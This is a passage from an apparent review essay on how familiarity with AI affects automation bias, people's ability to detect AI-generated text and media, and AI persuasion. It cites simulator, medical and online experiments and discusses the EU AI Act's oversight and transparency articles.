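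A new model can disturb these habits. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, much as it had been when they started. They chose to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work in mind, so the model may not have been the only cause. Still, the result suggests that familiarity is partly specific to a particular system. Someone with three years of chatbot experience may briefly behave like a beginner after an upgrade, so a study run that week could give different results from one run a month later.

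WildChat users are not typical, however. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled the most active Copilot users, and that many WildChat conversations were automated requests. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share. Over time, Copilot users narrowed their range of tasks and topics by about 10% to 30%, while less active WildChat users widened theirs.

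Logs also leave out much of what matters for trust. They show that a user asked for medical information in the same style as last month, but not whether the user believed the answer or checked it elsewhere. Attitudes could therefore change as quickly as they did in the DeepMind experiment with almost no trace in the logs. The attitudes in that experiment might also have levelled off after a second or third week, as phrasing does after a few conversations.

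### How familiar the public has become

National surveys can show how many people have the experience these studies examine. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys published in 2026 in which around a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI daily. If respondents were mainly thinking of chatbots, most of this use must have begun after ChatGPT's release, so the older studies could not have covered it.

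Question wording may explain part of the gap between the countries. Some people count reading a search engine's AI summary as using AI, and others count only a conversation with a chatbot. For the same reason, a rise between 2025 and 2026 would be informative only if surveyors had asked the same question of comparable samples in both years.

AI can be widely used without being widely trusted. Ho and colleagues cite research in which more than half of users reported low trust in AI, and note that people may have little choice about using it when so many services include it. A regulator who wants to update an old finding about trust therefore needs to know both how many people use AI and how trust differs between users and non-users.

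Even well-designed survey series usually sample different people each year. Like the overall Copilot figures, they cannot separate changes in existing users from the arrival of new ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking respondents when they began using AI, then tracking how answers from people who started in the same year change as that group gains experience. They would still need to follow some of the same individuals to find out whether the sceptics had changed their minds or stopped using AI.

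## Automation bias in trained and experienced users

People who use AI every day could become better at catching its mistakes because they have seen more of them, or worse because they have stopped checking for them. Experience of the task, experience of the tool and knowledge of how the tool fails can affect this differently. For example, a radiologist who has read mammograms for 20 years may have used a particular AI tool for only a week and never learned which kinds of image it gets wrong. Most studies cover only one of these kinds of familiarity.

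### Why people stop checking

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning makes an error of commission, and one who misses a real fire because no warning appeared makes an error of omission. Researchers call the lack of monitoring that often leads to such errors *complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

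Checking less after a long run of correct outputs can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes an hour. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one output in 60 is wrong. Someone who starts with no idea of the error rate and sees n correct outputs in a row can estimate the chance that the next one is wrong as 1/(n + 2), a standard rule in probability theory. The estimate is 1 in 12 after ten correct outputs and falls to 1 in 60 after 58.

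People who have stopped checking a system's output don't notice its errors, so they count them as further successes and become even more confident. A good record on ordinary cases also provides little evidence about unusual ones, where a system may fail much more often. In medicine, skipping the check saves the clinician time, but the patient bears the consequences of any error.

This would explain why, in the review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. People also defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

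### The first simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

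Over eight flights with 100 events in total, the aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with only 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed something different, and only one student followed none of them. The flights took just over an hour, so these errors evidently did not require long experience with the aid.

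The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid was correct, and about six fewer among the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, an aid would do more harm than good if it was wrong on more than about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, because people might check a worse aid more carefully and because some errors in a cockpit matter far more than others.

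### Experience of the task

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of one.

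The pilots had the right experience and beliefs but didn't act on them, so an airline that tested its crews by questionnaire would have concluded they were safe.

In radiology, experience has helped more. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists at three levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. The 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

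| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the very experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced ones. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group was almost 26 points more accurate but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. As in the trial in Pakistan, part of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions reflects help from good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

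The figures also can't be applied directly to a clinic, where a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long. A more accurate product would make fewer errors, but radiologists might catch a smaller share of them because they would have less reason to look for them.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller study, compared radiology residents at two levels of training as they judged written breast-imaging cases accompanied by a language model's estimate of risk. Here too, the more senior group had lower odds of being misled by the estimates (odds ratio 0.09). If the estimates misled junior residents in half of their decisions, that ratio would put senior residents at about 8%. The study had only 20 residents, so the true difference could easily be much smaller, and written cases leave out the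 work of interpreting an image.

Experts probably do better because they can form their own opinion and notice when the advice conflicts with it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level. This comparison is more informative than the one in the mammography experiment because it shows that people would have done better without advice.

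But specialists do not always defer to AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which dermatologists relied rather little on AI advice and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. This study also had 223 participants and may be the same as the one mentioned earlier.

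### Experience of the tool

Employers would most like to know about automation bias in people who have worked for years with a system that is nearly always right. There is very little evidence about these users because most experiments introduce the tool and test for bias on the same day.

In August and September 2025, Choudhury and colleagues recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians, who each judged a language model's advice on 21 fictional patients. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. After each decision to accept or reject, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

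The system gave four correct recommendations and then a wrong one, which 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted. After learning that it was wrong, the participants saw ten more wrong recommendations over the rest of the session and accepted 51% of them. This gives no sign that seeing the system fail made them better at rejecting bad advice. However, the cases varied in difficulty, and the later errors may have been harder to spot.

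Before they learned the correct answer, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in correct ones. They made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with the 52% they would have achieved by rejecting every recommendation. But they often accepted recommendations they trusted less, much as the pilots acted on a single warning despite their doubts about it.

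Some of this may not be automation bias. Nurses do not normally make diagnoses, and no group judged the cases without AI, so participants may have accepted wrong advice because they had no better answer. Participants with more than ten years of experience lost more trust than the others when the advice was wrong, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample and concerns trust rather than whether they accepted the advice.

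People can lose trust in a system after an error, as they did in the experiments on algorithm aversion, without learning to recognise errors. They may then reject more of its good advice as well. The nurses and physicians rejected 16% of the correct recommendations, or 13% excluding cases in which time ran out before they answered.

### Knowing how a system fails

Skitka's second experiment tested whether people make fewer errors if they know about automation bias. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also told that they had to, and received an explanation of the two types of error and how to avoid them.

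The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Explaining the bias reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but had no effect on errors of omission. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people a chance to remember their training, while nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event.

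Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not watch the instruments all the time, but many real co-pilots cannot either.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since even the best-informed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Training is still useful, but it is harder to say how long the benefit lasts. Skitka's students used the simulator minutes after hearing about the bias, whereas an employee may not meet a serious error until many months after a course.

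Knowing that a system makes mistakes is not enough to prevent automation bias either. Students in Skitka's first experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they afterwards estimated that its instructions had been right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

Practice with failures may work better than a warning. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people and a simulated spacecraft life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong advice from an automated aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had not seen it fail, though this did not remove the risk completely. One reason may be that they had seen what a wrong recommendation looked like and had practised the steps for detecting one.

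The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of more general training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Even so, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors, compared with 90.5% in the group without them. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6).

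That average covers all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap on the affected cases was about 37 points. It would be larger among those who read the advice, since about 30% of physicians did not consult ChatGPT. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a large automation bias remains after a substantial course in AI literacy, even if the course helped.

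Little research has measured automation bias in medical students who have not begun clinical training, according to *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026). The paper describes a pilot exercise for second-year students that combined a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with a web application containing a chatbot.

To identify the wrong answer among twenty plausible ones, a clinician needs either medical knowledge or specific knowledge of the tool, for example that it tends to overlook drug interactions. Knowing that language models in general make things up is not enough. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Fluent writing could also increase this trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that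 had tested it directly.

### Losing the ability to check

If experts resist bad advice because they can reach their own conclusions, they need to keep that ability. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports concerns that doctors could lose it, but no measurements of such a loss. Loss of skill came up as a possible risk in a small set of trial interviews, and the paper cites a review suggesting that relying on AI could gradually leave doctors with fewer chances to practise diagnosis.

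Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. They compared only examinations that doctors performed without the AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

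The study was observational. The patients in the two periods were different people, and changes in workload or in who was referred could have contributed to the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. Doctors who had become used to seeing growths highlighted may have searched less carefully when the software was off, which would be closer to complacency than to lost ability. Inattention might disappear within days of working without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Patients may also have benefited overall if the doctors found more growths with the AI than they used to find without it.

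The study also casts doubt on how long the mammography result will hold. The very experienced radiologists of 2023 had presumably spent most of their careers reading images without AI. A radiologist with 20 years of experience in 2045 may have had AI suggestions from the first day of training. If unaided practice protected the 2023 radiologists from automation bias, equally long experience with AI will not protect later ones as well.

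### What European law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act relies on people to catch the errors of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. *Article 14* of the Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's website, requires providers to make it possible for the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

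This requirement does not apply yet. The Act originally set a date of August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm VdA.

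The evidence supports making users aware of automation bias as one safeguard among several, but not as the main one. In the most favourable experiment, explaining the bias prevented about a third of one type of error and none of the other. The pilots already knew that they should not rely on a single warning. A provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and argue that this enabled people to remain aware of it, without any evidence that they catch more mistakes. Regulators could object that Article 14 also requires systems that people can oversee *effectively*, which is a requirement about results.

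For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found no benefit from a second crew member, but her pairs watched the same screen together and could each leave the checking to the other. Two people working separately may do better, provided that neither skips their own check because the other is doing one.

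Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support them. Users are more likely to miss a system's errors if they have several other tasks or cannot easily verify its output, and employers control much of that. *Aviation Today* mentions a study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. A difference that large suggests that changing the equipment can matter more than telling people to be careful.

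The 2026 amendment also weakened the Act's general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support its development. A stricter duty to run courses might not have achieved much, given how the trained physicians performed. An employer would learn more by occasionally planting known errors in routine work, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them, and counting how many the staff catch. Repeating this every few months would show whether they catch fewer as they get used to the system.

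## Telling synthetic content from human work

People who come across an article, a portrait or a voice message often have to work out for themselves whether a human or an AI made it. Findings about how well they do this are unusually hard to tie to a particular period, because both the people and the AI generators keep changing.

In the best-known early study, Clark and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by people or by a model. Without training, the workers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's texts from human ones. Guidelines and examples raised accuracy only to 55%, according to *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025). People had done better against weaker models. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies with accuracies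 of 67% on product reviews by models from before 2019 and 71% on web text by GPT-2.

Other experiments produced results similar to the GPT-3 one. Stanford HAI describes one in which people judged whether profiles from a dating site, Airbnb and a freelancing site were written by AI, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. *AI vs. Human* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, early 2023) summarised recent research as showing that people were largely unable to tell AI writing from human writing. But hardly any of the participants in those experiments could have seen much AI writing, because ChatGPT did not exist yet.

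How accurately people tell AI text from human text depends heavily on genre, even when the same model wrote the AI text. Wang and colleagues list a study in which people were right about 57% of the time for news and 78% for social media comments, with GPT-3.5 writing the AI texts for both. A 21-point difference between results from two different years could therefore come entirely from a difference in genre.

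### Suspicion and discrimination

If half the items in a test are synthetic, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy combines two rates that researchers should report separately. The *hit rate* is the share of AI items that people call AI, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of human items that they call AI. Someone can raise their hit rate simply by becoming more suspicious of every item.

Suppose a reader judges 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, then reads some alarming news about fakes and judges 200 similar texts.

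| | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% |
| After the news | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% |

The reader now catches 40% more of the AI texts but is no better at telling the two kinds apart. The measure of this ability, d′, equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Before the news, d′ is 0 − (−0.52) = 0.52, and afterwards it is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52.

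A test that contained only AI texts would have shown accuracy improving from 50% to 70%. In everyday reading, where AI texts may be rare, the same change could do harm. If 50 of 1,000 articles were by AI, the reader would catch ten more AI articles (35 instead of 25) but wrongly suspect 190 more human ones (475 instead of 285).

Something like this happened on the Reddit forum that Elmas followed. A bot summarised the members' comments on each post as a score from 0 (certainly real) to 100 (certainly AI). Over about a year, the average score rose by 1.6 points a month for AI items and 1.3 points a month for real ones, and the two trends did not detectably differ. The odds that the forum would call a real item AI grew by about 16% a month. Over the whole period, the forum correctly labelled 95 of 119 AI items but called 55 of 166 real ones AI.

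The members may still have learned new cues. If later posts came from better generators, their accuracy would have fallen without such learning. Data from the forum can't show whether this happened, because members choose what to post and may pick whatever they expect to fool the others.

Some experiments make it hard to separate suspicion of AI text from the ability to detect it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (*Can Humans Tell?*, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and concluded that humans cannot reliably tell whether a person or a language model wrote them. But about 98% of the texts came from language models, so if people saw all the texts equally often, only about 46 judgments concerned human writing. People's ratings of the two kinds differed by d = 0.04, and I estimate the interval at -0.25 to 0.33. That rules out a strong ability to tell them apart in the average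 participant, but not a modest one.

Participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of texts more accurately (r = 0.35). But this correlation could reflect suspicion alone, because anyone who distrusts every text will score well when nearly all of them are machine-written.

### Do frequent users recognise AI writing?

The most impressive detectors so far are the five frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues. After the GPT-4o articles described earlier, they judged 240 more, half of them written by AI. These included articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, and some that a model had paraphrased or tried to disguise. The five's majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

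Voting accounts for part of this success. Individually, the five classified between 79% and 96% of the articles correctly. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will misclassify only 0.9% of articles, or two or three in 300. The mistakes of these five probably were fairly independent, because they looked for different things. For example, only one of them noticed the names that models tend to invent, such as Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's articles.

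A teacher who marks essays alone does not have this protection. Each of the five experts wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human articles. At those rates, a teacher marking 100 human-written essays would wrongly suspect between 1 and 12 students.

The researchers also chose the experts partly for their accuracy. To find others like their early top scorer, they tested ten people who had edited AI text on five articles that had fooled most of the original judges. Five people passed, and four of them then reached the required 90% on the full set of 60. The entry requirement therefore partly explains the experts' 92.7% hit rate on those 60 articles. The results on the 240 later articles are more convincing because the researchers had already picked the experts. Some frequent users clearly have this skill, but it may not be typical, since six of the ten experienced recruits did not qualify.

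The results of *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* seem to conflict with this. Its Czech participants identified the human text in 55.4% of pairs without feedback and 65.1% with it. How often they used language models did not predict their success in either group. Both studies used GPT-4o, so a better model cannot explain why the Czech participants did so much worse than Russell's experts.

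The Czech result about usage is imprecise. The researchers measured usage on an eight-point scale, and the 95% interval for the group without feedback is wide enough to allow, for example, an accuracy of 50% at one end of the scale and about 70% at the other.

The type of use may matter more than the amount. The Czech study recorded only how often people said they used language models. Russell's experts used them for writing, and most worked as editors, writers or proofreaders. One of Russell's four weak judges used chatbots every day but worked in finance and operations and did not use them for writing. One person is weak evidence, but someone who asks a chatbot for facts or formulas has less reason to notice its prose style.

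The Czech texts were also shorter, at about 100 words each, compared with about 640 for the GPT-4o articles. Longer texts contain more clues. If every 100 words provided the same amount of independent evidence, the z-value of a person's accuracy would grow with the square root of the length. Texts of 640 words would then raise accuracy from 55% to about 63% for people without feedback, and from 65% to about 84% for those with it. This rough model suggests that length alone would not make an ordinary reader as accurate as an expert, but that length and feedback together would come fairly close.

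Russell's experts received no feedback during the study, but they may have had plenty beforehand. People who ask a chatbot to write something know that AI wrote the result, so each request gives them a correctly labeled example. By contrast, the Czech participants who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain. They also tended to assume that a human wrote the more readable text, although they usually found the AI text more readable.

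Wang and colleagues provide further evidence that expertise and material both matter. They recruited 19 native speakers of nine languages, who all studied or worked with language models. These experts averaged 87.6% accuracy, but only 50.1% on Arabic tweets and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Only one person judged each of these two sets, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) found that 214 people judging texts in ten genres were right 59% of the time, which is a better current estimate for readers in general. Their accuracy hardly improved during the task. The old conclusion that people cannot tell is therefore nearly right for many readers, though some experienced readers do far better. Those experts may lose their advantage, because the newest model in Russell's study dates from late 2024 and the experiment with GPT-4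 and GPT-5 showed that a new model can make detection much harder.

### Faces, voices and video

The meta-analysis *As good as chance*, based on searches in 2024, pooled 56 papers on text, images, audio and video. People's overall accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. The paper describes this as chance performance because the interval includes 50%. For audio, the estimate was 62%, but the interval ran from 38% to 83%, which is compatible with anything from poor to very good detection.

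The latest meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still images of faces. It combined 51 experiments with 13,197 participants and found an accuracy of 56.1%, above chance. People were better at recognising real faces than fake ones. The two papers differ on whether accuracy is above chance, but their overall estimates are less than one percentage point apart.

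Neither average is a good estimate of accuracy on content from current generators. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, point out that most earlier work on faces used older systems, particularly StyleGAN2 from 2020. In their experiment, untrained people's accuracy was about 57% when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, close to the meta-analysis average. It was about 78% for faces made through GPT-5 and 89% for those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 model.

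Portraits from newer generators were easier to detect, partly because many looked too polished. The choice of real photographs may also have contributed, because they came from a collection that developers had used to train StyleGAN. StyleGAN's fakes were therefore likely to resemble them in style. Someone trying to deceive people with a newer generator could ask it for a less flattering picture.

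Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, describe their result as a snapshot. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people judged portraits that were either real or generated by GPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Their average accuracy was 85.2%. But two thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-generated, so a person who always answered "AI" would score about 67%.

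People who reported more exposure to AI were more accurate (a correlation of 0.25 among phone users). They may have been better at spotting AI portraits or just more inclined to suspect that a portrait was AI-made, since either would raise accuracy in this test. Accuracy also fell by about 0.6 points per year of age among phone users, so an online sample of young adults could greatly overstate how accurate the whole population is.

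The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Judging how well people can tell the two apart also requires knowing how often they accept genuine recordings. If they accept 80% of those too, they cannot tell the difference, but if they accept 98%, they have some ability to. Skill at detecting AI-generated faces may not carry over to voices, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no general skill that covers both.

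Video gives people more cues to judge by. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and wrongly flagged 21% of real ones, for an accuracy of 76%. They made more mistakes on the deepfakes but were equally confident about both. In *Is this real?*, people outperformed a detection algorithm on videos but had trouble with images, which they tended to accept as real. Participants with better internet skills were better at telling deepfake videos from real ones.

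### Training people to spot fakes

In a training experiment, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 524 people to one of five face generators and to general or specific training. The general course was a five-minute video about flaws found across all five generators, followed by ten practice questions with explanations. The specific course was shorter and covered only the generator the person would be tested on. The table shows how accuracy changed when people judged one picture at a time.

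| Generator | After general training | After specific training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 points | +10.4 points |
| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 |

General training did little for people judging GPT-5 faces, who caught more of the fakes but also rejected more of the real photographs, much like the reader who had seen alarming news. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training made people reject so many more real faces that their overall accuracy fell. Specific training caused no clear increase in false alarms for any generator, but outside an experiment people seldom know which generator to prepare for.

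Every participant in Guo's experiment received some training, so it cannot show how much people would have improved with practice alone. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), people who did the task without training did not improve. The choice of pictures also affects scores. In the same study, untrained people recognised 57% of the fakes in one set of images and 70% in another. If the pictures in Guo's second test were easier, the gains would look too large. The comparison between general and specific training is more reliable, because both groups saw the same pictures.

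The benefits seem to last. Five months later, 342 participants repeated the final test without further training, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. Accuracy was also similar on new pictures from the same generators. Each combination of generator and training had only about 34 people, so the study could have missed a moderate decline in one group. People who enjoyed the first test may also have been more likely to return.

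The follow-up measured how well people remembered what they had learned, but it did not test how well those lessons work on newer generators. After five months, 78% of participants still looked for unnatural skin and 74% for an overly perfect style. If the next generation of models produces ordinary-looking skin, people who keep relying on these cues may accept fakes with more confidence than people who never took the course.

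Other training studies have found smaller gains. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge deepfake videos before and after corrective feedback. On one of the two video collections, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Across both rounds, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points on each collection.

Stockner and colleagues found an average accuracy of 62.2% in face experiments that tried to improve detection. *As good as chance* reports 65.1% for methods that include feedback, help from AI and exaggerating the flaws in a fake. Both averages include tests in which people had help, so they do not show how well people can learn to detect fakes unaided. The review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* calls the results of such interventions mixed.

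### What Article 50 assumes about people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules to help the public recognise synthetic content. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did so. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

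Two of these duties depend on what people can recognise. A chatbot needs no notice if its nature is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Act also defines a deepfake partly as content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". If the public became good at spotting a certain kind of fake, a company could argue that it no longer had to disclose fakes of that kind. The Act does not specify what share of people would have to recognise the content, or how to measure this.

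Current evidence gives companies little support for such an argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation. Even if people improved so much that 90% of them could recognise a fake video, one seen by a million people would still deceive 100,000. Regulators should also look beyond the average, because older people and those with little experience of AI may be much easier to fool.

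The duty to add machine-readable marks would remain useful even if people became excellent at detecting synthetic content. Loth and colleagues favour a related approach, in which software attaches a cryptographically verifiable history to content when someone creates it. Their experiment is weak evidence that people cannot tell synthetic content from human work, but the case for such records requires only that many people make mistakes.

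Marks can disappear when people take screenshots or repost files. Elmas also cites research in which attackers who knew how a fingerprinting system worked could remove or forge its marks in more than 80% of cases. People will therefore continue to encounter unlabeled fakes, and training can still help them recognize these.

If the wider public becomes as suspicious as the Reddit forum, photographers and witnesses will have more trouble getting people to believe authentic pictures. Article 50 requires labels on synthetic content but does not require proof that real photographs are genuine. A missing label does not prove that a picture is real, because people who want to deceive others have no reason to label their fakes. A verifiable record of a picture's history can help if cameras and editing programs create one for real photographs too.

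## Persuasion when people have met AI before

People can recognise an argument as AI-written and still find it convincing, so getting better at spotting AI writing would not necessarily protect them from persuasion. Experience might protect them in other ways, such as by teaching them that a chatbot will produce confident arguments for whatever position its operator chooses. If so, today's findings will overstate how much AI changes the opinions of more experienced users.

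Researchers can measure how quickly the effect of one conversation fades by contacting the same people again months later. To learn whether people are becoming harder to persuade, which is a separate question, they have to compare people with more and less experience of AI, or run the same experiment in different years. There is now good evidence on how quickly the effect fades, but very little on whether people are becoming harder to persuade.

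### How much AI moves opinion

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired people taking a ten-question quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. Another model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over humans.

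Political experiments from the same period found effects of very different sizes. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting people talk with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. These results don't form a trend, because people don't change their minds equally easily about a quiz answer, a presidential candidate and a little-known policy.

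The best current estimates come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested ordinary online workers, elite debaters, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All figures in the table are points on a 100-point scale.

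| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

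The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. With replies of about 55 words and a delay of a minute and a half, it made about 12. The finding that AI out-persuades experts therefore depends on a text chat in which the AI can write at length, and may not hold for a phone call. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

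AI also raised more money than canvassers in a separate experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

### When nobody asked for the argument

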